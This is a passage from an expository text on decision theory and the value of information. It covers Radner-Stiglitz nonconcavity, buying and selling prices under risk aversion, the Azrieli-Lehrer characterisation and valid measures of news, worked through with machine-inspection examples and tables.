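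| Strength t | Buyer, price 0.4 | Buyer, price 0.5 | Valuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.0100 |
| 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| 0.50 | 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.2500 |

At a price of 0.4, the buyer purchases whatever the result until t passes 0.1, because a fail leaves the belief at 0.4 or above. Up to that point the experiment has no value, and after it the value is (t − 0.1)/2. At a price of 0.5, the buyer starts out indifferent, so any result settles the choice and the value is t/2. The valuer adjusts the estimate a little after every result, and the value is t². De Lara and Gossner call these cases confident, undecided and flexible, and show that the same person can be in any of them, depending on the prior. A homeowner who thinks a loss unlikely buys no insurance, and would still buy none after slightly worse news. At some higher probability of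 loss, the homeowner is indifferent between no cover and a substantial policy, and a little news is most valuable there. Above that probability, the homeowner adjusts the amount of cover smoothly, and a little news has a small positive value.

For the confident buyer and the valuer, the value has zero slope at t = 0. The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved in 1984 that this happens under conditions that look mild: there are finitely many states and signals, the signal probabilities change smoothly as t rises from 0, and some optimal plan prescribes the same action for every signal at t = 0 and changes continuously from there.

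The proof uses the fact that each row of an experiment's table adds up to 1. If t rises slightly from 0, the probabilities in a row change, but the changes add up to zero. The plan still assigns nearly the same action to every signal, so moving probability from one signal to another adds almost nothing to expected utility.

Information that is useful but has no initial marginal value must have increasing returns somewhere. Suppose the confident buyer pays k for each unit of t. Tests with t below 0.1 cost money and add nothing, and each unit of t beyond 0.1 adds 0.5. The buyer therefore chooses the perfect test if k is below 0.4 and no test if k is above it. This sudden drop in demand causes trouble in economic models that need demand to change smoothly with price.

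Chade and Schlee found no error in the theorem, but they showed that its conditions are restrictive. The condition on the optimal plan depends on both the chooser and the tests, so they looked for separate conditions on each. For the chooser, it is enough that utility is strictly concave in the action, which makes the best action unique. The undecided buyer does not meet this condition, and the buyer's best plan jumps as soon as t is above zero. For the tests, every posterior must approach the prior as t goes to zero. They also extended the theorem to infinitely many states and signals, which most economic applications use, by adding conditions on how fast the signal probabilities change.

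A rare but conclusive result violates the condition on posteriors. Suppose a test finds a fault in a faulty machine with probability t and never finds one in a sound machine. However small t is, finding a fault lowers the belief that the machine is sound to 0. If the machine's price is 0.4, the test is worth 1/2 × t × 0.4 = 0.2t, which increases with t starting from t = 0. At t = 1/3 it is worth 0.067, exactly as much as Test A, because Test A's certificates never change this buyer's decision.

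How the signal depends on t can matter just as much. The theorem applies if the signal is tθ plus normally distributed noise, but fails if it is √t × θ plus the same noise, because √t has infinite slope at zero. Chade and Schlee note that the second form is the natural one when t counts independent observations. They think this form suits a consumer learning about a product's quality better than a firm learning about demand.

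De Lara and Gossner worked out the marginal value of the first moment of observation for several kinds of signal. In the machine example, the buyer might watch a noisy gauge whose average reading depends on the machine's condition, or wait for breakdowns, which are more common in faulty machines.

| Signal | Confident | Undecided | Flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy gauge, watched for time t | zero | infinite | positive |
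| Breakdowns during time t | zero, or positive if one breakdown changes the action | positive | positive |
| Two equally likely results that move the belief by t | zero | positive | zero |

The differences come from how far the belief moves on average. With the gauge, the average movement is proportional to √t and the average squared movement to t. With breakdowns, both are proportional to t, because the belief makes a large jump with a small probability. De Lara and Gilotte (2007), in *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, showed that if the average movement shrinks faster than t, the marginal value is zero for every chooser. This condition depends only on the signals, and they describe it as tight because information that violates it has a positive marginal value in some decision problem.

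The result also depends on how one measures the amount of information. Chade and Schlee prove that if the first unit has no marginal value but a positive marginal cost, preferences over amounts stay non-convex under any increasing relabelling of t. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, instead changes which experiments count as a given amount. He measures an experiment by how far its posteriors spread from the prior on average, and lets the chooser take the most useful experiment of each amount. The value of information is then concave in its amount, with a positive marginal value at zero.

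For example, one can measure the spread by the average squared movement of the belief. The even test with t = 0.1 has a spread of 0.01. So does a lottery that gives the buyer a perfect test with probability 0.04 and no test otherwise, since a perfect test has a spread of 0.25. At a price of 0.4, the even test is worth nothing, but the lottery is worth 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.008. Whitmeyer finds that when there are finitely many states and useful actions, small amounts of information are worthless at almost every prior if the chooser must instead take the least useful experiment of each size.

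## Measuring the value in utility or in money

W(E) is measured in utility, but an inspector charges a fee in money. To compare the two, suppose that every action pays money and that the buyer has the same increasing utility function U over total wealth in every state. There are then three common ways to measure an experiment's value.

The *expected utility increase* is the value of information from the earlier sections, W(E) − V(p). The *certainty equivalent* of a gamble is the sure sum that the buyer judges as good as the gamble. The *certainty equivalent increase* is how much this sum rises when the buyer can see the signal for free before acting. The *buying price* is the most the buyer should pay for the signal before seeing it. It is the fee b that makes the expected utility of paying b and acting on the signal equal to that of acting without the signal.

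Utility and money each give a complete ranking of experiments, but the rankings can differ, even within one decision problem. *Lottery Acquisition versus Information Acquisition* (Hazen and Sounderpandian, 1999) describes a person who would prefer information source A to source B if both were free, yet would pay more for B. Such a person can be maximising expected utility.

### A reversal

Suppose a buyer has $10,000 and logarithmic utility, U(x) = ln x. A dealer offers two small machines and two large ones, and the buyer can take at most one. Exactly one of the small machines is sound. With probability 1/2 one of the large machines is sound, and otherwise both are faulty. A sound small machine brings a profit of $4,000, a sound large one brings $10,000, and any faulty machine loses $4,000. Without an inspection the buyer takes nothing, because a machine picked at random has no expected profit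 and could lose $4,000.

One inspector can find the sound small machine, which amounts to a sure gain of $4,000. Another can find the sound large machine if there is one, which amounts to an even chance of $10,000 or nothing.

| | Small machines | Large machines |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility increase | 0.336 | 0.347 |
| Certainty equivalent increase | $4,000 | $4,142 |
| Buying price | $4,000 | $3,820 |

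For the large machines, the certainty equivalent of the buyer's final wealth is √(20,000 × 10,000) = $14,142. The buying price b solves (20,000 − b)(10,000 − b) = 10,000², which gives b = $3,820.

The ranking changes because the buyer is poorer after paying, and a person with logarithmic utility takes fewer risks when poorer. With $10,000, the buyer prefers the even chance of $10,000 to the sure $4,000. With less than $8,000, the buyer prefers the sure $4,000. In the buying price calculation, the buyer has about $6,000 left after paying and so prefers the sure $4,000.

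If both inspections have the same fee, the buyer should inspect the large machines when the fee is under $2,000 and the small ones when it is between $2,000 and $4,000. The expected utility increase ranks the inspections correctly for someone who gets one free, and the buying price ranks them correctly when the fee is close to the most the buyer would pay. If the fees differ, the buyer has to compare the expected utility of each inspection after paying its fee.

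Bakır and Klutke (2011), in *Information and preference reversals in lotteries*, give a condition that rules out such reversals for a risk-averse person whose risk aversion falls as wealth rises. If one source has the higher expected utility increase at every level of wealth from zero up to the present one, it also has the higher buying price. In their own example of a reversal, the buying prices are only three cents apart, at $2.95 and $2.98, and the cubic utility function is convex at those levels of wealth, so it describes someone who likes risk. They found similarly small differences in many of the counterexamples they generated and expect most reversals to be slight. The gap of $180 above is larger, but it requires a fee of nearly 40 per cent of the buyer's wealth.

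A fee can also change what the buyer does with a result. Take Test B again, with a machine that gains $600 if sound and loses $400 if faulty, and a buyer with logarithmic utility and $500. If the test is free, the buyer buys the machine after a pass, when it is sound with probability 3/4. A buyer who has paid $70 for the test has $430 left, and a faulty machine would reduce that to $30. This buyer should refuse the machine even after a pass, so the $70 is wasted. The buying price of this test is about $33.

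*Monotonicity of the Selling Price of Information with Risk Aversion* (Bakir, 2015) compares the buying price with the *selling price*, the least a person would accept to give up access to the information. The selling price adds to wealth only in the decision made without information, whereas the buying price reduces wealth in the decision after every possible signal. Within one problem, the selling price ranks experiments in the same order as the expected utility increase.

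### When the measures agree

Within one decision problem, the increase in expected utility and the increase in certainty equivalent always rank experiments the same way. Each increase has the same starting point for every experiment, and the certainty equivalent with an experiment E is higher exactly when W(E) is higher.

Hazen and Sounderpandian showed that the buying price always agrees with them if utility is linear or exponential. Exponential utility has the form U(x) = 1 − e^(−x/ρ), where ρ is the *risk tolerance*, and a larger ρ means less aversion to risk. Paying a fee b multiplies the term e^(−x/ρ) by e^(b/ρ) for every action and in every state, so the fee never changes which action is best. It lowers every certainty equivalent by b, so the buying price equals the certainty equivalent increase. The same is true of linear utility because each dollar always adds the same utility.

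The 1999 paper also claimed the converse, that only people with linear or exponential utility avoid reversals. *Ordinal Equivalence of Buying and Selling Prices for Information* (Hazen, 2025) corrected this. If each source in a problem reveals everything the previous one does and more, a later source is never worth less than an earlier one, so buying and selling prices rank the sources the same way whatever the utility function. The converse does hold for someone whose buying and selling prices give the same ranking in every decision problem they could face with the same utility function.

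### Comparing information across problems

A company may want to know which of its departments would gain more from information. Abbas and Hazen (2025), in *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, consider two departments that share an exponential utility function. Department 1 can do nothing or take an even gamble between gaining and losing $1,000. Department 2 can take a sure $1,000 or a gamble that gains $2,000 with probability 0.9 and loses $2,000 with probability 0.1. Each can learn the outcome of its own gamble before choosing. The figures below are for a risk tolerance of $3,000.

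| | Department 1 | Department 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalent without information | $0 | $1,261 |
| Certainty equivalent with information | $459 | $1,884 |
| Buying price | $459 | $623 |
| Expected utility increase | 0.142 | 0.123 |

Department 2 would pay more, but Department 1 gains more utility. Department 2 starts from a better position, where the utility curve is flatter, so each extra dollar adds less utility. Abbas and Hazen report this conflict for risk tolerances from about $2,200 to $4,850. Above $4,850, both measures favour Department 1. The same formulas also give the same conflict for risk tolerances below about $1,700.

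With exponential utility, the expected utility increase and the buying price rank experiments the same way within a single problem, because every experiment starts from the same certainty equivalent. Abbas and Hazen prove that, across all problems with a shared utility function, these two rankings agree only if utility is linear. The same condition applies to the expected utility increase and the certainty equivalent increase. The certainty equivalent increase and the buying price rank experiments the same way across problems if and only if utility is linear or exponential, and then they are equal.

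These theorems don't settle which measure the company should use, so Abbas and Hazen compare the departments' results with head office's. If the departments' payoffs are independent and add up, head office can treat all the decisions as one problem. With exponential utility, it finds the same buying prices as the departments do but different increases in expected utility. At a risk tolerance of $3,000, the increases are 0.093 for Department 1's information and 0.123 for Department 2's. This ranking agrees with the buying prices and reverses the ranking by the departments' own utility increases. That is a good reason for departments to report values in money, but it depends on exponential utility. If a company takes bigger risks as it grows richer, its utility isn't exponential, and its departments' buying prices need not match head office's.

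### Risk aversion has no steady effect

More cautious people do not necessarily value information more, even though it reduces uncertainty. Hilton (1981), in *The Determinants of Information Value*, found that some features of an information source have a consistent effect on its value, but that features of the decision and the decision maker, including risk aversion, do not.

Bleichrodt, Crainich and colleagues (2020), in *Risk aversion and the value of diagnostic tests*, prove that more risk-averse patients would give up more health for a perfect test when the disease is rare, and less when it is common. Suppose an untreated patient has 100 points of health if healthy and 40 if sick, and treatment raises the sick to 60 but lowers the healthy to 80. If the chance of disease is 10 per cent, a risk-neutral patient would give up 2 points for the test and a patient with logarithmic utility would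 give up 3.7. If the chance is 60 per cent, they would give up 8 and 6.1 points respectively.

When the disease is rare, neither patient would take the treatment without a test. The test raises the worst outcome from 40 to 60, which matters most to the cautious patient. When the disease is common, both patients would take the treatment anyway, and the test raises the best outcome from 80 to 100, which widens the spread of outcomes.

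Investments follow a similar pattern. According to *Effects of Risk Aversion on the Value of Information* (2013), if two people would both reject an investment without information, the more risk-averse one values information less. If both would accept it, the more risk-averse one values perfect information more, but not necessarily partial information. In both settings, then, greater risk aversion raises the value of perfect information if people would choose the riskier option without it, and lowers that value if they would choose the safer one.

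*The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference* explains more generally that information is worth most to someone who is indifferent between the actions, and less as their preference for one of them grows. A person who becomes more cautious can move towards indifference and then past it, so the value of information can rise and then fall.

### When one problem values every experiment more

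Risk aversion has no consistent effect on the value of experiments. *Making Information More Valuable* (Whitmeyer 2026) identifies the changes to a decision problem that do raise the value of every experiment, whatever the prior. A change that replaces the value function V with V̂ makes every experiment at least as valuable as before, at every prior, if and only if V̂ − V is convex. Value here means the increase in expected utility.

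Let D = V̂ − V. The change in an experiment's value is the average of D over the posteriors minus D at the prior. If D is convex, this change is at least zero by Jensen's inequality. If D is not convex, some line segment between two points on its graph lies below the graph at some belief. With that belief as the prior, an experiment whose posteriors are the beliefs at the segment's two endpoints is worth less under V̂ than under V.

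At a price of 0.4, the original buyer's value function is max(q − 0.4, 0). Suppose the buyer can now also buy the machine and resell it with a guarantee, which earns an extra 0.2 if the machine is sound and costs an extra 0.8 if it is faulty. The guarantee adds q − 0.8 to the expected utility of buying, so it is worthwhile only when q is above 0.8. The difference D between the new and original value functions is therefore max(q − 0.8, 0). At the even prior, the value of Test A rises from 0.067 to 0.117, because a certificate now leads to a guaranteed resale. The value of Test B stays at 0.075, because a pass raises the belief only to 0.75. Because D is convex, no experiment loses value at any prior, but Test A now ranks above Test B instead of below it.

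Suppose instead that the new option is a short lease, which yields 0.25 if the machine is sound and −0.1 if it is faulty. Leasing is best for beliefs between about 0.29 and 0.46, so it replaces refusing at some beliefs and purchasing at others. D rises to 0.04 at a belief of 0.4 and then falls back to zero, so it is not convex. At a prior of 0.4, adding the lease reduces the value of a test that moves the belief to 0.35 or 0.45 from 0.025 to zero, because the buyer now leases after either result.

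Whitmeyer proves that adding one useful action makes every experiment at least as valuable as before if and only if the new action is best only at beliefs where one particular old action used to be best, as with the guarantee. A weaker condition is enough if the prior is fixed. At the even prior, the lease cannot lower the value of any test, because buying is still the best choice without a test. Removing some useful actions while keeping others always makes some experiment less valuable at some prior.

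Changes in risk aversion also fail the test, except in special cases, because they shift the beliefs at which the buyer switches from one action to another. Multiplying all utilities by a number above 1 passes the test, but it raises only the value in utility, not the value in money. A loss of wealth has this effect on someone with exponential utility. Every experiment then raises the person's expected utility by more than before, but the most they would pay for it stays the same.

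## Which complete rankings come from a decision problem

A decision problem gives every experiment a number. Suppose an observer sees the number a person gives to every possible inspection of the machine, and knows what each inspection does but not the person's prior, actions or utilities. Azrieli and Lehrer work out which sets of numbers could have come from someone who updates by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat answered a similar question about shoppers by working out which records of prices and purchases are consistent with maximising some utility function.

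### Two conditions on the numbers

A function W on experiments is *additively separable* if there is some function v of beliefs such that, for every experiment E,

W(E) = Σ_s π(s) v(q_s)

In other words, each result contributes its probability times a score v that depends only on the posterior. Azrieli and Lehrer call W *convex* if merging results never raises it. For example, the inspector might merge two results of Test A by reporting only "certified" or "not certified". They prove that W gives the values of experiments in some decision problem if and only if it is additively separable and convex. Surprisingly, these two conditions are sufficient. The reason they are necessary is familiar: the value function V can serve as v, and a chooser who hears two results separately can always treat them as one.

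Additive separability refers to a function v that the observer cannot see, so Azrieli and Lehrer split it into two conditions on W alone. One is *reducibility*: merging two results that lead to the same posterior leaves W unchanged. The other is *independence of irrelevant signals*. Write E_S for the experiment E with the results in a set S merged into one, and take another set T that shares no results with S. The condition is

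W(E) − W(E_S) = W(E_T) − W(E_S,T)

so the loss from merging the results in S is the same whether or not the inspector has also merged those in T. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the inspector runs Test A or Test B, and the report names the test. At a price of 0.4 this is worth 0.171 to the buyer. If the inspector stops distinguishing a found fault from an unclear result, the buyer loses 0.008. If the inspector stops distinguishing a pass from a fail, the buyer loses 0.0375. The first loss is 0.008 in either case, because what the buyer does after Test A has no bearing on what to do after Test B.

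None of the three conditions follows from the other two. Each score in the table breaks exactly one of them.

| Score for a test | Independence of irrelevant signals | Reducibility | Merging never helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of possible results | holds | fails | holds |
| Chance that the buyer purchases at 0.4 | holds | holds | fails |
| Lower of its values at prices 0.4 and 0.6 | fails | holds | holds |

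Printing passes on two colours of paper increases the number of results without giving the buyer any more information. The seller cares about the chance of a purchase, which is 1 with no test, 5/6 with Test A and 1/2 with Test B, so the seller gains if the inspector merges a pass and a fail into one uninformative report. The last score is that of a cautious buyer who does not know what price the seller will ask.

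Azrieli and Lehrer also show that respect for the Blackwell order can replace the convexity condition. The two conditions are equivalent when W is additively separable, although respect for the Blackwell order appears to be the stronger one, since merging is only one way of garbling an experiment.

### Building the decision problem

If W meets the conditions, the observer can work out v from the numbers. For example, an unclear result from Test A leaves the buyer with a belief of 3/7. At a price of 0.4, a report of only whether the result was unclear has a value of 0.100. If the inspector also reveals the machine's true condition whenever the result is unclear, the value rises to 0.233. The extra 0.133 arises only after an unclear result, which has probability 7/12, so learning the truth at a belief of 3/7 is worth 0.133 ÷ (7/12) = 0.229. Azrieli and Lehrer subtract this from the value of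 a perfect test, 0.30, to get v(3/7) = 0.071.

The buyer's value function gave V(3/7) = 0.029, but both figures are right because v(q) = V(q) + 0.6(0.5 − q). The added term is a fair side bet that pays 0.3 if the machine is faulty and loses 0.3 if it is sound, so it changes no experiment's value. Azrieli and Lehrer prove that v is unique up to adding linear terms that are zero at the prior.

The last step is to find actions and utilities that produce v. Because W is convex in Azrieli and Lehrer's sense, v is a convex function of beliefs. It therefore has a tangent at any belief r, meaning a linear function that equals v at r and never exceeds v elsewhere. Azrieli and Lehrer make each tangent an action. The utility of action r in a state is the tangent's value at the belief that gives that state probability 1. Because the tangent is linear, the expected utility of action r at belief q is the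 tangent's value at q. This is never more than v(q), and it equals v(q) when r = q, so the highest expected utility at q is v(q).

Take v(q) = q² with two states, where q is the probability that the machine is sound. The tangent at r is 2rq − r², which equals −r² when the machine is certainly faulty (q = 0) and 1 − (1 − r)² when it is certainly sound (q = 1). These are the utilities of the valuer who estimates the machine's worth as r and loses the squared error, plus a bonus of 1 for a sound machine, which no action affects. The observer can therefore recover the valuer's problem from v.

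The buyer's value function, max(q − 0.4, 0), gives a much smaller problem. The tangents at beliefs below 0.4 are all the same horizontal line, which represents refusing, and those at beliefs above 0.4 are all the line for buying. The graph has a corner at 0.4, where many lines touch it. One of them has slope 1/2 and represents buying a half share in the machine, which is never better than both other actions. In general, finitely many actions are enough if and only if v is convex and *piecewise linear*, meaning that it is made up of finitely many flat pieces. The valuer's parabola has no flat pieces, so no finite list of permitted estimates reproduces it.

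The construction can fail at beliefs of 0 and 1. For example, one score for a test is the probability that it settles the machine's condition for certain, which is 5/12 for Test A and 0 for Test B. This score is additively separable, and merging results never raises it. But its v is 1 at beliefs of 0 and 1 and 0 everywhere else, so it has no tangent of finite slope at those two beliefs. An action that gives utility 1 when the buyer is certain, with only a finite penalty for error, would also attract a buyer who is almost certain. The score therefore needs an action with a utility of minus infinity when wrong, which Frankel and Kamenica allow for this kind of reason.

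### Experiments without noise

The question is older than this answer. In 1991 Gilboa and Lehrer, in *The Value of Information*, asked it about experiments without noise, in which the state determines the signal. Such an experiment sorts the states into groups and tells the chooser which group contains the true one. They found a full characterisation and a close link with cooperative game theory, the study of what coalitions of players can achieve together. States take the part of players, and groups of states that produce the same signal take the part of coalitions. What a coalition can achieve is the most utility that one action can yield over its states, weighted by the prior:

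w(S) = max_a Σ_{θ in S} p(θ) u(a, θ)

The value of the experiment is the sum of w over its groups. Azrieli and Lehrer note that the translation fails when signals are noisy, because one state can then produce several signals, so they work with posteriors.

Splitting a group can never lower the value, but that is not the only constraint. Suppose the machine has exactly one fault, in the engine, the gearbox or the pump. Three mechanics each check a different part and report whether the fault is there, while a full diagnosis names the faulty part. Suppose somebody values the full diagnosis but places no value on any single mechanic's report. This gives a complete ranking in which more detail never lowers an experiment's rank, but no decision problem yields it.

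Define the engine gain as the prior probability that the fault is in the engine, times what the owner gains in that case by switching from the action they would take without a report to the best action for an engine fault. Define the gains for the other two parts the same way. The full diagnosis is worth the sum of the three gains. The engine mechanic's report is worth at least the engine gain, because the owner can switch if the mechanic finds the fault and otherwise keep the original action. The same holds for the other two reports, so the values of the three single reports must add up to at least the value of the full diagnosis. If each report is worthless, so is the diagnosis.

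### Scores for single pieces of news

The worth of a single result, once it has arrived, matters to an editor choosing a headline or a client who pays an inspector by results. Frankel and Kamenica call a measure of information *valid* if it equals the value of news in some decision problem. The measure d(q, p) depends only on the posterior q and the prior p. They prove that it is valid if and only if it has three properties:

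- *Null-information*: news that leaves the belief unchanged measures zero.
- *Positivity*: no news measures less than zero.
- *Order-invariance*: if a person sees the results of two tests, the expected total is the same whichever test comes first.

Order-invariance rules out an obvious candidate, the distance between prior and posterior. With an even prior, a perfect test moves the buyer's belief from 1/2 to 0 or 1, a distance of 0.5. If Test B follows, it adds nothing, so the total is 0.5. If Test B comes first, it moves the belief by 0.25, and the perfect test then moves it by 0.375 on average, for a total of 0.625. A client who paid by distance would therefore reward the inspector for running the weak test before the perfect one. Frankel and Kamenica show that, in the setting they study, valid measures are the only payment schemes that never give a reason to delay disclosure. Squared distance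 is order-invariant, with a total of 0.25 in either order, and it comes from the decision problem of a forecaster scored by the Brier score.

With more than two states, the usual Euclidean distance between two beliefs also fails, as does any other *metric*, a measure of distance under which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. For one fixed prior, however, the average distance from prior to posterior is a valid measure of a whole test's value. At an even prior, it is twice what the test is worth to the buyer who faces a price of 0.5. For this to work at every prior, the price would have to change with the prior, and no single decision problem has a price that depends on the buyer's belief.

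Every valid measure comes paired with the cost of uncertainty in the same decision problem, and on average it matches the fall in that cost. The best-known pair comes from information theory. The *entropy* of a belief q is

H(q) = −Σ_θ q(θ) log q(θ)

which is zero at certainty and highest when all the states are equally likely. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of a posterior q from a prior p is

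d(q, p) = Σ_θ q(θ) log(q(θ)/p(θ))

With logarithms to base 2, both are in bits. They are equal on average but can differ for individual results. The table shows what happens when the optimist, who is initially 80 per cent sure that the machine is sound, commissions Test B.

| Result of Test B | Probability | Posterior probability of sound | Fall in entropy | Kullback–Leibler divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
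| Pass | 0.65 | 0.923 | 0.331 | 0.085 |
| Fail | 0.35 | 0.571 | −0.263 | 0.194 |
| Average | | | 0.123 | 0.123 |

A fail leaves the optimist more uncertain than before, so the reduction in entropy is negative and cannot be the value of the news. The divergence is positive, and it is larger for the fail, which is the more surprising result. Entropy and the divergence both come from the problem of the forecaster with logarithmic utility described earlier. They also come from the problem of choosing a code for messages about the state to minimize expected length.

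The same tangents explain the pairing. At the posterior, the tangent drawn to the value function at the prior gives the expected utility of the old action, and the gap between the tangent and the value function is what the person gains by switching. Mathematicians call this gap a *Bregman divergence*, and any concave measure of uncertainty that is zero at certainty has one, so entropy has no special standing here. In the even-prior example, Test A lowers entropy by 0.425 bits on average and Test B by 0.189, so entropy ranks A above B. As Azrieli and Lehrer point out, this ranking comes from one decision problem among many, and the Blackwell order does not rank the two tests.

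Frankel and Kamenica show that, with two states, every valid measure is a weighted collection of buyers like the one in the running example, each facing a different price r. If all prices between 0 and 1 have equal weight, the collection's value for a test is proportional to the valuer's. If the weight at price r is 1/(r(1 − r)), the collection's value is the fall in entropy, so entropy puts heavy weight on buyers for whom the machine is almost free or costs almost as much as a sound one is worth.

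### From numbers to a bare ranking

So far the observer has had a number for every experiment, but people more often say only which of two tests they prefer. Any increasing transformation of W ranks the tests in the same order, and most such transformations destroy additive separability. At a price of 0.4, the buyer gets 0.3 with a perfect test, 0.1 with no test and 0.2 with a coin toss between the two. Squaring gives 0.09, 0.01 and 0.04, so the coin toss is no longer halfway between the others. The squared values violate Azrieli and Lehrer's conditions, even though someone who ranked tests by them would choose exactly as the buyer does. The 2008 published version of their paper therefore characterises the rankings as well as the functions.

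A condition on rankings can be stated with mixtures instead of numbers. A *mixture* of experiments E and G runs E with some probability t and G otherwise, regardless of the state, and tells the chooser which one it ran. Its table has the columns of E multiplied by t next to the columns of G multiplied by 1 − t. Wang shows that the value of a mixture is the weighted average of the values of its parts. Any ranking that comes from a decision problem must therefore satisfy the *mixture condition*: if E ranks above F, then a mixture of E with any G ranks above the mixture of F with G in the same proportions, and if E and F tie, so do the mixtures. In expected utility theory, the same condition on lotteries is called independence.

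The cautious buyer from the earlier table violates it. This buyer does not know whether the price will be 0.4 or 0.6 and ranks each test by the lower of its values at those two prices, where a value is the gain over having no test. One simple test, a fault-finder, flags one in three faulty machines and never flags a sound one. Another, a certifier, certifies one in three sound machines and never certifies a faulty one.

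| | Gain at price 0.4 | Gain at price 0.6 | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fault-finder | 0.067 | 0 | 0 |
| Certifier | 0 | 0.067 | 0 |
| Coin toss between the two tests | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

At a price of 0.4 the buyer would purchase anyway, and the lack of a certificate lowers the belief only to 0.4, so the certifier changes nothing. At a price of 0.6 the buyer would not purchase anyway, and finding no fault raises the belief only to 0.6, so the fault-finder changes nothing. The ranking is complete, and it respects the Blackwell order because a more informative test is worth at least as much at both prices, so the lower of its two values is at least as high. But the fault-finder and the certifier tie at zero, while a coin toss between them ranks above both. In a single decision problem the coin toss would have to tie with them, so no prior and utilities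 can produce this ranking. Changing the numbers while keeping their order does not help, because the violation involves only the order.

The seller's ranking of tests by the chance of a purchase fails in the opposite way. It satisfies the mixture condition, because that chance is an average over results, but it puts no test above Test A. The two requirements are therefore separate, and together they are nearly enough for a ranking to come from a decision problem. Suppose a complete and transitive ranking depends only on the posteriors that each experiment produces, satisfies the mixture condition and has no jumps, so that whenever F lies between E and G some mixture of E and G ties with F. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem for lotteries then assigns each experiment a number so that every mixture gets the average of its parts' numbers. These numbers satisfy independence of irrelevant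 signals, because an even mixture of E_S and E_T leads to the same posteriors, with the same probabilities, as an even mixture of E and E_S,T. If the ranking also respects the Blackwell order, Azrieli and Lehrer's construction turns the numbers into a decision problem, with utilities of minus infinity where certainty requires them.

In *Revealed Convex Preference*, Quah and Tang (2026) ask when a finite number of observed strict choices between experiments fit a ranking that respects the Blackwell order and never places a mixture below the worse of its two parts. This requirement on mixtures is weaker than the mixture condition, since it allows people to like mixtures for their own sake. Whenever such a ranking exists, the choices also fit a cautious buyer who has finitely many decision problems in mind and judges each experiment by its lowest value among them. Suppose instead that someone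 chooses Test A over a coin toss between Tests A and B, and on another occasion chooses Test B over the same coin toss. Neither a cautious buyer nor a single decision problem can explain these choices, because they rank the mixture below both its parts.

### What an observer can learn from a ranking

If a ranking comes from a decision problem, an observer can use a finite list of comparisons from Whitmeyer to find where each action is best. The same comparisons identify the actions, up to their names, as long as no two have the same utility in every state. The method relies on ties that occur only when the value function is straight over some range of beliefs, and on strict preferences that occur only when it bends. With an even prior, three comparisons identify the buyer who faces a price of 0.4.

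| Observed comparison | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| The certifier ties with no test | One action is best at every belief from 0.4 to 1 |
| A test that certifies 2/3 of sound machines and finds 1/2 of faults ties with the same test when it reports only "certified" or "not certified" | One action is best at every belief from 0 to 0.4 |
| Test B ranks above no test | The best action changes between 1/4 and 3/4 |

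In the middle comparison, an unclear result puts the belief at 0.4, and merging it with a found fault gives a belief of 0.25. If the buyer switched anywhere below 0.4, merging the two results would make the test less valuable to the buyer. Together, the three comparisons leave 0.4 as the only belief at which the buyer can switch. The observer can then predict what the buyer will do after any result of any test, without having seen any purchases.

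The observer still doesn't know how much the decision matters. Whitmeyer proves that comparisons alone cannot identify the utility function, because doubling all the utilities leaves every comparison unchanged. The observer also needs some cardinal information, such as Test B giving 0.075 more utility than no test. A finite number of such differences, together with the comparisons, fixes the utilities up to a term that depends only on the state.

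With three or more actions, knowing the beliefs at which a person switches actions is not enough to determine how that person ranks the tests. Suppose someone has a stake in two machines that are either both sound or both faulty, one priced at 0.4 and the other at 0.6. This person switches at beliefs of 0.4 and 0.6 however large each stake is. The fault-finder helps only with the cheaper machine and the certifier only with the more expensive one, so the person prefers whichever test helps with the larger stake. An observer can find out which test that is by asking for more comparisons. Comparisons with mixtures are especially useful because they show the ratio of the gains from two tests as well as their order. The original buyer is indifferent between Test B and a 3/8 chance of a perfect test, and between Test A and a 1/3 chance of one, so the gains from Test B and Test A are in the ratio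 of 9 to 8.

As with the optimist, the prior cannot be identified, even from differences in utility. Azrieli and Lehrer's theorem leads to the same conclusion, because none of its conditions depends on the prior once reducibility refers to results whose columns in the table are proportional. So if the numbers fit a chooser with one prior that gives every state positive probability, they fit a chooser with any other such prior. The three comparisons identify the likelihood ratio of 2/3 that the buyer and the optimist share, and Whitmeyer restates the whole identification result in terms of such ratios.

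To recover the prior, the observer needs richer data and a restriction on utility. In *An Axiomatic Model of Persuasion*, Jakobsen (2021) studies a sender who ranks experiments knowing that a receiver will see the result and then choose an action that affects them both, as the seller does with the buyer. The data are the sender's ranking of experiments for each menu of actions the receiver might have, together with the receiver's choices from each menu after each signal. Jakobsen gives axioms, which use the same kind of mixture as above, under which the sender correctly foresees the receiver's choices and the receiver follows Bayes' rule. All the priors and utilities can then be recovered from the sender's rankings. The actions give prizes whose utility is the same in every state, which rules out the rescaling that kept the optimist's prior from being identified. The sender and receiver may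 also be one person at two dates, such as someone who decides today what to learn before acting tomorrow, when they expect to have different tastes.

Kitano and Yanagita (2026), in *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion*, drop the assumption that the sender controls what the receiver learns. Their sender expects that a more informative experiment may replace the chosen one and judges each choice by the worst replacement. At a price of 0.4, a seller who commissions Test A expects a sale with probability 5/6. If the buyer might respond to any report by paying for a perfect second opinion, the seller's worst case is a sale with probability 1/2, the same as for Test B. Commissioning nothing still gives a certain sale, since they assume that the buyer then has no report to check. To identify which replacements the sender fears, they need even more data than Jakobsen, namely a single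 ranking of all pairs of a menu and an experiment.

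## Why different decision problems rank experiments differently

An observer can learn about a buyer's problem from how the buyer ranks tests, because different problems usually lead to different rankings. In the running example, changing only the price of the machine can reverse the order of Tests A and B.

### Reversals by price and by prior

The table gives the values of the two tests at an even prior.

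| Price | Test A | Test B | Better test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.333 | 0.300 | A |
| 0.30 | 0.250 | 0.225 | A |
| 0.40 | 0.167 | 0.175 | B |
| 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.125 | tie |
| 0.60 | 0.100 | 0.075 | A |

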